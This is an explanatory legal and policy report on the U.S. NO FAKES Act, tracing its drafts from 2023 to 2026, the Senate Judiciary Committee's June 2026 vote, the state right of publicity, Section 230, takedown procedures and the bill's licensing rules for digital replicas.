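# The NO FAKES Act and the Senate Judiciary Committee's vote of June 2026

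## What the bill is for and how a bill passes the Senate

The NO FAKES Act (S. 4591, short for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) is a U.S. bill that would give every person a federal property right over realistic computer-generated copies of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on June 18, 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked attempts to pass it on September 30 and November 17. As of December 2026, neither chamber has passed it.

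### Digital replicas

The bill's term for these copies is "digital replica". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the same term for a video, image or audio recording that someone has digitally made or altered to depict a person realistically but falsely. "Deepfake" means much the same thing. The bill's definition is somewhat narrower because the copy must be new, computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular individual. It does not cover cartoons or human impressionists.

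The subject drew wide attention in April 2023, when somebody released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song whose AI-generated vocals imitated Drake and The Weeknd. Neither artist knew of it before its release. Spotify users played it more than 600,000 times, and social media posts of the song passed 15 million views, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Later that year the actor Tom Hanks warned his fans that an AI copy of him was advertising a dental plan without his permission. Private people are targets too. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024), Cruz tells the Senate about a high school student who took a classmate's picture from the internet, used AI to turn it into a nude and shared it with the rest of the school.

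The Copyright Office cites researchers who concluded in 2023 that explicit material made up 98% of deepfake videos online, and that 99% of the people depicted were women. These figures exclude cloned voices, including those that criminals use in phone calls. One attorney got a call from what sounded like his son, asking him to wire $9,000 for a bond. The NO FAKES Act might not help him much, because it imposes liability for making a replica available to the public, and a call to one person may not count as that.

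Some replicas are welcome. The country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke, used AI to release his first song in over a decade. A flat ban on replicas would have covered that song too, which is a reason for the bill to give people a right to allow or refuse replicas of themselves.

### The law a victim can use today

A person whose face or voice appears in someone else's advertisement already has one main remedy, the right of publicity, which is a right under state law to control the commercial use of one's name, image or voice. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024) gives the example of a manufacturer that puts a famous athlete's face in a television commercial without asking her. She can sue, and a court can order the manufacturer to pay damages and stop showing the commercial.

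Sources disagree on how many states recognize the right. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, cites a study that found it in 35 states as of 2020. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, says all fifty states and the District of Columbia recognize some form of it. The counts probably differ in how they classify states where people sue under an older "right of privacy" that serves a similar purpose.

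The right of publicity varies widely from state to state. Some states' laws apply only to advertising, while others reach any use that profits the user, such as a video game character based on a real person. Some let anyone sue, while others allow claims only from people whose identity has commercial value. The right lasts 20 years after death in Virginia, 70 in California, 100 in Oklahoma and possibly forever in Tennessee; in other states it may end at death. State laws also differ on whether they cover imitations of a voice or only the artist's actual voice, which is the main question for AI clones. The law of the state where the person lives often decides the case, so two singers who live in different states and are cloned on the same fake duet could have quite different claims.

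Eight states have passed statutes specifically on AI replicas, by Byte Back's count, beginning with Tennessee's ELVIS Act in 2024. Some mainly protect performers or the dead, while others protect any identifiable person. A company that advertises nationally may therefore face liability in some states for an AI-altered clip that is lawful in others.

The right of publicity is little help to the classmate in Cruz's story, because it concerns commercial use and a student who posts a fake to humiliate someone isn't selling anything. Congress has dealt with sexual fakes separately in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. No comparable federal statute covers a fake recording in which a teacher seems to use a racial slur, so the teacher would have to try a defamation claim or whatever privacy law the state has.

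The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, does let a person sue when the use of their identity is likely to make consumers believe that the person endorses a product. Hanks might have had such a claim over the dental advertisement. But some courts allow these suits only by people the public would recognize, which excludes nearly everyone.

### Why copyright does not cover a voice

Copyright mostly doesn't help a singer whose voice is imitated, because it protects works fixed in a medium, such as a song or a recording, and a voice is not a work. Copying a Drake recording infringes the copyright in that recording, but making a new recording that merely sounds like Drake does not, because section 114(b) of the Copyright Act leaves such imitation outside the rights of the recording's owner. This rule makes sense for cover bands, but the Copyright Office has asked Congress to make clear that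 it does not block laws against unauthorized voice replicas.

YouTube removed "Heart on My Sleeve" after a copyright complaint, but the complaint concerned a sample from another recording, not the imitation of Drake. Without the sample, that complaint would have had no basis.

The person in a photograph also often has no copyright claim to bring, because the copyright usually belongs to the photographer. The estate of the comedian George Carlin was in a stronger position when it sued in January 2024 over a comedy program that used an AI imitation of his voice, but it still needed two bodies of law. It claimed copyright infringement for the copying of Carlin's works to train the AI model, and it relied on California's right of publicity for the use of his name and likeness in promotion.

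### Section 230 and the platforms

A victim with a good claim still has to find somebody to sue. The Copyright Office worried that many of the people who spread replicas would be anonymous or unreachable, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Recommends Unassignable Federal Right to Digital Replicas* (2024) reported. The victim could try to sue the platform that carries the fake, but Section 230 of the Communications Act generally bars lawsuits that would hold an online service liable for material that other people supply. Even a platform that receives a complaint and leaves the fake up can defeat the suit in most cases.

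Section 230 has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal copyright law clearly qualifies. Courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity does, according to the Congressional Research Service, so Section 230 may block a claim against a platform in one court but not the same claim in another.

One sentence in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would classify the new law as one pertaining to intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230, so platforms could not claim that section's immunity from claims over digital replicas under the act. The Copyright Office had recommended an exclusion from Section 230 two years earlier. If Congress enacted the same protection as a privacy right and did nothing else, platforms could continue to claim immunity.

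### Notice and takedown

A platform that was liable for every upload from the moment it appeared could hardly accept uploads, so a law that removes a platform's immunity needs to replace it with some other protection. Congress did this for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A copyright owner who finds an infringing upload sends a notice to the platform's designated agent, identifying the work and the upload. If the platform promptly removes the material and meets some ongoing conditions, such as having a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, it owes no damages for having hosted it. Lawyers call this conditional protection a safe harbor. The uploader can reply with a counter-notification, stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The platform forwards the reply to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business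 days, unless the complainant goes to court first.

The platform never has to decide who is right. This keeps costs down, but it also favors the person complaining. A platform that removes whatever people complain about runs very little risk, while one that takes time to assess a complaint may lose its safe harbor, so a weak notice can work as well as a strong one until the uploader answers. Copyright disputes can often be settled by comparing two files, but a clip of a senator's face and voice doesn't show whether the senator agreed to it, and people may disagree about whether it is satire. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, traces the takedown procedure in the NO FAKES Act to the DMCA, and much of the dispute over the bill concerns how well that model suits digital replicas.

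### From introduction to law

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced S. 4591 on May 20, 2026, with fifteen cosponsors, including Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Most bills get no further, because committees do not have to act on them. If a committee does act, it holds a markup, a meeting where members debate the text, vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the full Senate.

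A substitute amendment strikes out everything after a bill's enacting clause (the opening "Be it enacted" formula) and inserts a new text, but the bill keeps its number and sponsors. The committee adopted one for S. 4591 on June 18. Anyone who looks up the bill will find both versions in the U.S. Senate's official print, first the May text that the committee struck out and then the June text. They differ in substance. For example, the May version counts games among the "user uploaded material" that triggers some platform duties, while the June version excludes what players generate inside a video game. Formally, the substitute remains the committee's recommendation until the Senate adopts it.

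The committee approved the bill by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no", the chair judges which side has won, and nobody records how each member voted. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, describes the result as unanimous. However, Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) names four senators, including Cruz, who voiced concerns about the bill, so it is safer to say that no opposition went on record.

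After the vote, the committee reports the bill, meaning it formally returns the bill to the Senate with its recommendation. Chuck Grassley, the committee's chair, did this on June 24, and the bill became No. 446 on the Senate's legislative calendar, the list of bills ready for the floor. Being on the calendar doesn't guarantee that a bill will be debated or given a date. In practice, the majority leader chooses which bills come up.

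From there a bill can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route is unanimous consent. A senator asks the Senate to pass the bill immediately, and the presiding officer asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the bill passes without a recorded vote. A single objection ends the attempt, but the bill stays on the calendar and its supporters can ask again another day. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Cruz alone blocked Blackburn's September 30 attempt.

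The slow route is ordinary debate, where a lone opponent can delay a bill but cannot stop it. Senators can generally speak for as long as they like unless the Senate votes for cloture, a motion to limit debate. Sixteen senators, as many as sponsor the bill, must sign the motion, and sixty must vote for it. Up to thirty hours of further debate can follow. The Senate may have to go through this process twice, once to take up the bill and once to end debate on it, before a simple majority can pass it. This can take a week or more of floor time, and a majority leader has other business to schedule, especially in December.

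If the Senate passed the bill, the House of Representatives would still have to approve the same text. House members have introduced a companion bill, but the House Judiciary Committee had not taken it up when Donaldson wrote on June 22. If the House changed anything, the Senate would have to agree to the change. The president could then sign or veto the bill, and Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If signed, the NO FAKES Act would take effect 180 days later.

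The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires, whatever stage it has reached. S. 4591 would lose its calendar number and its committee approval. Sponsors still in office could reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it would get a new number and start again in committee.

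## The three earlier versions, 2023 to 2025

S. 4591 is the fourth text called the NO FAKES Act. It follows a discussion draft of October 2023 and bills of July 2024 and April 2025, none of which became law. The same four senators backed all three: the Democrats Coons and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and the Republicans Blackburn and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Their basic idea, a property right in one's own digital replica, hardly changed. Most of the revisions concerned how easily other people could acquire the right and what platforms would have to do.

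### The discussion draft of October 2023

The senators released their discussion draft on October 12, 2023, six months after "Heart on My Sleeve" came out. The announcement, *Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis announce draft of bill* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2023), uses the song as its main example and notes that it was about to enter the streaming charts when the services removed it. A discussion draft has no bill number and is meant to collect objections. This one still had some wording in square brackets.

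The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2023* (2023) was four pages long. It covered computer-generated copies "nearly indistinguishable" from the real person, but only in sound recordings and audiovisual works, so it did not cover fake photographs. Anyone who made a replica without consent was liable, even if nobody else saw it, and so was anyone who distributed one knowing it was unauthorized. The right lasted for a fixed 70 years after death. News, documentaries, docudramas, criticism, satire and parody were exempt.

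The draft included the sentence that classifies the law as intellectual property, so platforms would have lost their Section 230 immunity without gaining a safe harbor. It also barred defendants from arguing that they had taken no part in creating or distributing the replica.

The most detailed early criticism was *Draft Digital Replica Bill Risks Living Performers' Rights over AI-Generated Replacements* (2023), by Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who specializes in the right of publicity. She argued that the draft could leave performers worse off than no bill would. A license was valid if the performer had a lawyer and signed a written agreement, or if a union contract governed it, but the draft did not limit its length or scope. A record label could therefore ask a new singer to sign over every AI performance she might ever give. Labels could also sue over replicas of artists under exclusive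 contract to them, and nothing in the draft prevented a label from suing the artist herself for using her own replica. Rothman thought the 70-year term would encourage studios to use replicas of dead stars instead of hiring living actors.

She also doubted that the bill was necessary. In her view, Drake and Tom Hanks already had "slam-dunk" claims under state law, and the real obstacle was Section 230, which Congress could amend without creating a new right. This is persuasive for Drake and Hanks, but less so for someone whose identity has no commercial value and who lives in a state that requires such value for a claim. That person would have no claim even if the platform lost its immunity.

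Rothman proposed limiting licenses to seven years, requiring court review of children's licenses, and ending the right at death. The next version of the bill adopted court review and partly adopted the other two proposals.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee legislated before Congress did. Its existing statute protected a person's name, photograph and likeness but not their voice, an awkward gap for a state where music supports more than 61,000 jobs, according to the Office of Governor Bill Lee's *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (2024). Lee signed the ELVIS Act, which added protection for voice, on March 21, 2024, and it took effect on July 1.

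The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) defines "voice" to include a simulation of it. A person can now sue over three kinds of conduct:

- using their name, photograph, voice or likeness in advertising or fundraising without consent;
- making their voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that they did not authorize it;
- distributing software or another tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize this.

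The second item does not require that the imitation be computer-made or highly realistic, so the law as written may cover human impressionists, whom the NO FAKES Act does not cover. The Tennessee exemptions for news, satire and similar uses add little to the protection that speakers already have, because they apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment".

Roll Call reports that the federal bill takes cues from the ELVIS Act and points to the provision that lets record labels sue. But the federal draft of October 2023 already had a similar provision, five months before Lee signed the Tennessee law. Two other features of the later federal texts look more like borrowings. Like the Tennessee law, these texts cover tools built to clone particular people and make the right after death depend on use. In Tennessee, the right lasts ten years after death and then continues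 until the heirs have gone two years without using it commercially.

### The hearing of April 2024

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property, which Coons chaired, held a hearing on the discussion draft on April 30, 2024. Witnesses disagreed sharply about whether protection should continue after death. The singer FKA twigs wanted an artist's rights to last forever, as she wrote in answers to Tillis that the U.S. Copyright Office quotes. Benjamin Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the film studios, told the senators that the law of defamation and privacy protects only living people. He said that letting heirs sue over a dead relative's dignity would be "a radical change in centuries of American law". Studios had an obvious interest in this argument because they make films about dead people, but the legal history supports it.

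The broadest constitutional objection came from Lisa Ramsey, a law professor. Congress can punish fraud and defamation without much difficulty because the First Amendment does not protect them, but Ramsey (2024) pointed out that a right over digital replicas also covers protected speech. The government would then have to justify the law in court. Restrictions on commercial speech, such as advertising, would face at least "intermediate scrutiny", which requires an important public interest and a law that fits it reasonably well. Restrictions on a song, a film or a political video would face "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling interest and a law drawn as narrowly as possible, and which laws often fail.

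### The 2024 bill

Coons introduced S. 4875, the *NO FAKES Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), on July 31, 2024. House members introduced their own version in September. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Act Reintroduced to Support from Both Big Tech and Creators* (2025) lists the House sponsors as three Republicans, led by María Elvira Salazar of Florida, and three Democrats, including Adam Schiff of California.

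The text had grown to 28 pages. Hughes, a law professor who followed the drafting, writes that Judiciary Committee staff worked through many drafts with the recording industry, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the film studios. All three endorsed the result.

The definition of a digital replica now included still images, and it excluded sampling, remixing and remastering authorized by the copyright holder. People could be liable only if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, both that the material was a digital replica and that the right holder had not authorized it. Someone playing with an AI program at home could therefore no longer break the law by accident, but knowingly making a replica without consent was still a violation.

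The licensing rules changed most. A living person could no longer transfer the right outright and could license it for at most ten years, in a signed document with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A minor's license needed a court's approval, could last at most five years and ended when the minor turned 18. Union contracts that dealt with digital replicas were exempt from all these limits. But the new version dropped the requirement that the performer have a lawyer, and it let an "authorized representative" sign in the performer's place.

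Rothman (2024), in *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate*, called the bill a major improvement but explained how the new limits could fail. Suppose the singer Charlie Puth had signed a bad contract with his first manager. The manager could license Puth's replica for advertising, and an advertiser could have it endorse a politician Puth despises. The advertisement would deceive the public, and Puth might have no claim because the use was authorized. The ten-year limit also did not cover material already made. If the license allowed it, an advertisement produced in the ninth year could still be running in the thirtieth.

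The term after death changed from a flat 70 years to an initial ten, renewable five years at a time up to a maximum of 70. If a singer died in 2030, her heirs would control her replica until 2040. To keep control until 2045, they would have to show authorized public use of her voice or likeness during the last two years of the first period and file a notice with the Copyright Office. They could keep renewing this way until 2100. Rothman objected that this rewards the wrong families, because heirs who sell a dead relative's performances can keep control for 70 years, while heirs who would rather not sell them lose it after ten.

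Platforms gained a safe harbor. A service that removed a replica as soon as "technically and practically feasible" after a valid notice would not be liable for having hosted it. The exclusions became longer and stricter. News and commentary now had to be "bona fide", and a documentary or biographical film lost its protection if it gave the false impression that the person had taken part. No exclusion applied to sexually explicit material.

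The bill would also have displaced state-law claims over digital replicas in expressive works. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Klobuchar, Tillis Introduce Bill to Protect Individuals' Voices and Likenesses* (2024) calls this a "workable national standard". That overstates how uniform the law would have been, because the bill spared every state law on digital replicas that existed on January 2, 2025, as well as state laws on sexual and election-related replicas, whenever they were passed. The ELVIS Act would have survived, and other states had five months before the cutoff to pass similar laws.

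The best-known opponent was the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. It called the introduced bill even worse than the draft and warned of a "hecklers' veto", in which anybody can get speech they dislike removed with a baseless accusation. EFF somewhat overstated the bill's breadth by quoting a definition of "digital replica" that matches the 2023 draft and lacks the words "highly realistic". Its main complaint doesn't depend on the definition, though, because removal is the safe choice for a platform under any DMCA-style procedure. The bill's penalty for a knowingly false notice was the greater of $5,000 or actual damages, which might not deter a large company or a politician.

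S. 4875 never left committee. Music Business Worldwide's *NO FAKES Act aimed at cracking down on deepfakes reintroduced* attributes this to a crowded calendar at the end of the session, when budget negotiations took up much of the time.

### What the Copyright Office recommended

The Copyright Office released its report on digital replicas on the day Coons introduced S. 4875 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2024). The office had asked for public comments in August 2023 and received more than 10,000. It concluded that Congress should pass a new federal law protecting everyone, famous or not.

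The report and the bill both confined the right to realistic replicas, required actual knowledge, allowed licenses but not outright transfers, and gave platforms a reason to remove material after a notice. They differed on four points.

The U.S. Copyright Office would not have made it unlawful simply to create a replica. It reasoned that people make replicas to experiment or to amuse themselves, and that the harm usually comes when they publish them. The sponsors accepted this argument in the next version.

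The office thought the purposes of the law did not require any protection after death. If Congress wanted some, the office suggested an initial term of less than 20 years, perhaps with extensions for personas still in commercial use. The bill's initial term of 10 years fits that suggestion, but its maximum of 70 years is far from the office's first preference.

It also wanted states to remain free to go further than the federal law, so it recommended against full preemption.

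The fourth difference was over free speech. The bill listed exempt categories, while the office preferred to let courts weigh each case. One possible version of that approach appears in the No AI FRAUD Act, a rival House bill of 2024, under which courts would ask whether the use was commercial, whether the work needed that particular person, and whether it competed with the person's own work. Balancing can deal with cases that no drafter foresaw, but a filmmaker may not learn whether a film was legal until the end of a lawsuit, and a platform that receives a notice has even less information to judge by. The sponsors kept their categories, but some uncertainty remains because these contain phrases like "consistent with the public interest".

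### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

While the NO FAKES Act was stalled, Congress passed a narrower law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar. It is now a crime under that law to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or made with AI. Platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, a deadline that the NO FAKES bills of 2024 and 2025 did not include.

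A single senator also held up this bill. In 2024 Cruz asked for unanimous consent to pass it, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, objected. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn' Blocked* reports that Booker gave no explanation. Cruz told the Senate that the other 99 senators had no objection and that 29 states had yet to criminalize sexual deepfakes. The Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar's *Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn, and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act* reports that the Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025. President Trump signed it in May.

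The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover fakes that aren't sexual. It would not have covered the Drake song, the Hanks advertisement, or a Maryland case that Blackburn's office cited in 2024 as a reason for the NO FAKES Act. In that case, police arrested a high school athletic director after he used AI to fabricate a recording of his principal making racist remarks about students and staff.

### The 2025 bill

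The four senators reintroduced the bill on April 9, 2025 as S. 1367, the *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Salazar introduced it in the House the same day with Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and two other members. The bill had grown to 39 pages. The license rules, the term after death and the list of exclusions were nearly identical to those of 2024, so neither Rothman's objections to the licenses nor Ramsey's constitutional argument had led to further changes in them. The new pages dealt mainly with technology companies.

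The bill no longer made it a violation to produce a replica, only to make one available to the public, as the Copyright Office had advised. Klobuchar's announcement still listed liability for people who "produce" an unauthorized replica, although that liability was no longer in the bill.

Companies that supply AI tools became directly liable, but only for products that were primarily designed to replicate "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorization, had little other commercial use, or were marketed for that purpose. A website that sells a Taylor Swift voice cloner would probably qualify, but a general video generator that can imitate Swift among many others would not, unless its maker advertised it for that purpose. The bill also expressly protected makers of general tools from liability for replicas that their customers publish.

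The important change for platforms was in what counted as knowledge of an unauthorized replica. Under the 2024 text, a platform could be liable if it learned of the replica in any way, such as from a newspaper. The 2025 text required that the platform had received a formal notice or a court order, or had deliberately avoided receiving one.

The removal duty also changed. The 2024 bill required platforms to remove "all instances" of the material. The 2025 bill required them to remove the item identified in the notice, and sites built around user uploads also had to remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. This is easier to automate but misses many copies. The first method named in the bill, a cryptographic hash, produces a different result if someone trims a second off the clip. Copies already on the site when the victim complained could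 also stay up if the notice did not list them, until the victim found them.

The sums at stake moved as follows. In each version an injured person could claim actual losses instead if they were higher.

| Who pays | 2023 draft | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual who violates the right | $5,000 per violation | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per work |
| Company other than a platform | $5,000 per violation | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per work |
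| Platform that fails to comply | $5,000 per violation | $5,000 per display or copy, usually with no cap | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |
| Platform that tried in good faith to comply | No separate rule | No $5,000 charges if it took reasonable steps to remove the replica promptly | $25,000 per work |
| Sender of a knowingly false notice | No penalty | $5,000 | $25,000 per notice |

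The $750,000 cap can greatly reduce what a large platform owes. Under the 2024 bill, a platform that ignored a notice and then showed a clip 100,000 times could in theory have owed $500 million, or at most $1 million if it reasonably believed that the clip was not a digital replica. Under the 2025 bill, it would reach the cap after 150 displays and owe $750,000, unless the victim could prove greater losses or win punitive damages.

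One change disadvantaged people who post replicas. A right holder could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify an anonymous uploader. The clerk had to issue it if the paperwork was in order, and no judge would first consider whether the video was, for example, a lawful parody.

The Judiciary Committee discussed the bill on May 21, 2025, at a hearing on AI deepfakes. Two weeks later Rothman (2025), in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, complained that the text had "ballooned" to satisfy Google and other technology companies and still did little for the people depicted. She saw a conflict with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, since a manager with a broad license might authorize intimate replicas without the performer's knowledge. She also thought the preemption clause might be unconstitutional. The clause still had a cutoff of January 2, 2025,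 so Tennessee and California could keep their laws, but states that had taken longer to deliberate could not pass equivalent ones.

### Why technology companies came to support it

OpenAI and IBM had supported the bill from the start. Both were on the sponsors' list of endorsers in August 2024, although Music Business Worldwide's headline in April 2025 presented OpenAI's support as new. The new supporters it named included Google, Amazon and Adobe. Google's support was the most significant because it owns YouTube, which would presumably receive a large share of the notices.

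YouTube announced its support on the day of the 2025 reintroduction and said it had worked with the record labels and film studios to reach a consensus. Its main argument was that a platform can't tell from a video whether the person in it agreed to appear, so it needs that person to come forward. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) gives a second reason. YouTube already had software to find copied music and video, backed by the DMCA's copyright rules. It was building similar software for faces and wanted a federal framework to go with it, but none existed for likeness.

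The text of the 2025 bill suggests further reasons for YouTube's endorsement, which the company did not give. The bill made liability depend on notices, limited the search for copies to exact matches and capped damages. A company that already handles copyright complaints on a huge scale could adapt to these terms fairly cheaply, probably more cheaply than a smaller competitor. The terms help explain why YouTube's endorsement came with this version, though they don't make its stated reasons insincere.

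OpenAI's position came under strain in the fall of 2025, when it released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. Users soon made realistic videos of people who had never agreed to appear, including the actor Bryan Cranston. In October OpenAI expressed regret, tightened its restrictions and repeated its support for the NO FAKES Act in a joint statement with Cranston and SAG-AFTRA. The 2025 bill would probably not have made OpenAI liable for offering the generator, because it was a general tool. But OpenAI would have had to respond to notices about videos in the app's public feed, like any other platform.

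### No easy way to contest a removal

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 bill let uploaders file a counter-notification. If YouTube removed a lawful parody, its maker had to sue the person who sent the notice in federal court within 14 days of learning of the removal. Even then, the bills allowed the platform to restore the video but did not require it to. Rothman remarked in 2024 that two weeks is very little time for ordinary people, and few of them would pay for a federal lawsuit over one video. The sponsors added a counter-notification to the May 2026 text after criticism from open internet groups, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

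## The right the 2026 bill would create

The sponsors introduced the fourth version in both chambers on May 20, 2026, with H.R. 8915 as the House companion. The same four senators led it, and its 16 Senate sponsors are split evenly between the parties. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) names five House sponsors: the Republicans Salazar, Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Laurel Lee of Florida, and the Democrats Dean and Becca Balint of Vermont.

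*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists three changes from the 2025 bill: the counter-notification, an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and technical fixes for music streaming. None of them concerns the right itself, but the committee's June text did adjust it, mainly in the rules on licenses and on people who have died.

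### What counts as a digital replica

To count as a digital replica, a copy must be "newly created", "computer-generated", highly realistic and "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual", where an individual is any human being, living or dead. An old photograph of an athlete is not newly created or computer-generated, so if an advertiser ran one, the athlete would have to rely on her state's right of publicity. The definition includes voices and visual likenesses but not names, so the bill does not cover an invented quotation attributed to Tom Hanks or a chatbot that only writes the way he talks. The law firm Paul Hastings, in *The Next Music Asset*, points out that the bill's right is much narrower than a general federal right of publicity.

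The bill does not say who must be able to identify the person. Requiring recognition by the general public would exclude most private people and defeat the sponsors' aim of protecting everyone. A court would probably accept recognition by people who know the victim.

The copy must also be part of a sound recording, an image, an audiovisual work or a "transmission". The word "transmission" presumably covers live fakes, such as a video stream in which someone appears with another person's face, even if nobody records it.

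The remaining condition separates fakes from genuine recordings. Either the person did not perform or appear at all, as with "Heart on My Sleeve", or the person did, but somebody has "materially altered" the "fundamental character" of the performance or appearance. Changing a senator's words in an interview so that she confesses to a crime would meet this condition, but brightening her face would not. The bill does not define "fundamental character", so it is unclear whether the condition would be met if a studio used AI to make an actor look 30 years younger in scenes he really filmed, or to dub him into Spanish in a clone of his own voice. Rothman, writing about the same words in the 2024 bill, thought they probably limit how far companies can reuse old performances in new works, but she called the extent of that limit uncertain.

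A remix also alters a real performance, so the definition could have covered much ordinary music production. To prevent this, the bill excludes sampling, remixing, mastering and remastering "authorized by the copyright holder", which is often a record label and not the singer. As far as the bill is concerned, a label that owns a 1995 recording could commission a dance remix without asking the singer, but it could not clone her voice from the recording and release a new song. If the remixer used AI to change the words of the second verse, a court would have to decide whether that still counts as remixing.

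Video game companies think the definition is too broad. *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, quotes the industry's trade association saying that the uncertainty "poses a real threat to existing games". The committee responded by changing other parts of the bill, for example by limiting liability when a replica resembles an obscure person purely by coincidence, but it did not change the definition. A game with a realistic, recognizable basketball star would still contain a digital replica, and its publisher would need a license or have to qualify for one of the bill's exclusions.

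### Owning and licensing the right

The digital replication right lets a person authorize or refuse the use of their digital replica, and the use of their voice or likeness in tools built to clone particular people. Under the bill, it is a property right that heirs can inherit but a living person cannot sell. The committee added a provision that nobody can take the right by force of law, whether through bankruptcy, a lien or a court order.

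What a living person can do is grant licenses, which may be exclusive and may cover all or part of the right. Every license must be in writing. The other rules depend on whose replica it is:

| | Living adult | Living minor | Person who has died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest license | 10 years | 5 years, and never past the 18th birthday | No separate limit |
| Who signs | The person depicted | The minor or an authorized representative | The right holder or a representative |
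| "Reasonably specific" description of uses | Required | Required | Required |
| Court approval | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Outright sale of the right | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

A five-year license that a singer signed on her 15th birthday in 2028 would end in 2031, when she turned 18. An adult's 25-year license would presumably be valid for its first ten years, because the bill makes a license valid "only to the extent" that it stays within the ten-year limit. The rest of the contract would continue, so a singer could still owe her label albums after the label's right to her replica had ended. The two sides could sign another ten-year license when the first ran out, and the limit still does not cover replicas already made.

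The committee's text would require adults to sign their own licenses. Until June, the bill let an "authorized representative" sign for them, so in Rothman's example, Charlie Puth's manager could have signed a license without Puth's knowledge.

A performer could still sign a bad license. Rothman asked in 2024 whether a license for "a series of short films" by one company would be specific enough. If so, the company could put the performer's replica into scenes she had never agreed to, including pornographic ones. Rothman also asked whether clicking through a website's terms of service would count as signing. The 2026 bill resolves neither question. Rothman gives the example of a Ukrainian student at the University of Pennsylvania. Somebody cloned the student without her consent and used the clone to advertise candy and voice support for Vladimir Putin. The bill would let her object to all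 of it. But if she had licensed her replica for candy advertisements, she might have no control over the rest of the script.

EFF also made this criticism in June, saying the bill could "undermine the rights of the people it is supposed to protect" because performers can license their likeness to studios and labels under limits that EFF considers too weak (Complete Music Update, 2026). The objection is weaker than it was against the 2023 draft, which had no time limit. But it still matters for beginners, who usually sign whatever the company offers them.

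The limits on living people's licenses do not apply if a union contract that "addresses digital replicas" governs the license. The argument for this exception is that a union can bargain for better terms than the statute offers, and Congress would not want to undo them. But the wording doesn't require better terms, so a contract that addresses replicas qualifies even if it gives performers little protection. The exception also removes the requirement of court approval for child actors covered by such a contract. Rothman objected that even a well-meaning union should not be able to replace a performer's own control over who uses the replica and how.

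The bill imposes no liability for conduct under a license or contract that predates its enactment. An actor who gave a studio unlimited AI rights in 2024 would apparently remain bound by that agreement, unless another law released him.

### Why record companies can sue

Under the bill, the right holder could sue over a digital replica, as could the parent or guardian of a right holder under 18. If the replica involves a recording artist, a company could also sue if it has an exclusive contract for the artist's services as a recording artist or an exclusive license to distribute at least one work that captures the artist's performance. The bill has no equivalent provision for film studios, so a studio could sue only if it had acquired rights in the replica itself.

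Labels have an interest in suing because a convincing fake Drake song competes with the real ones, and his label loses sales whether or not Drake wants to spend his time on a lawsuit. They also had reason to act sooner than the studios. Hughes compares the situation to the early internet, when piracy hit music first because a song was far easier to copy than a full-length television show. Artists can benefit too, since a label can pay for a case that a little-known singer could not.

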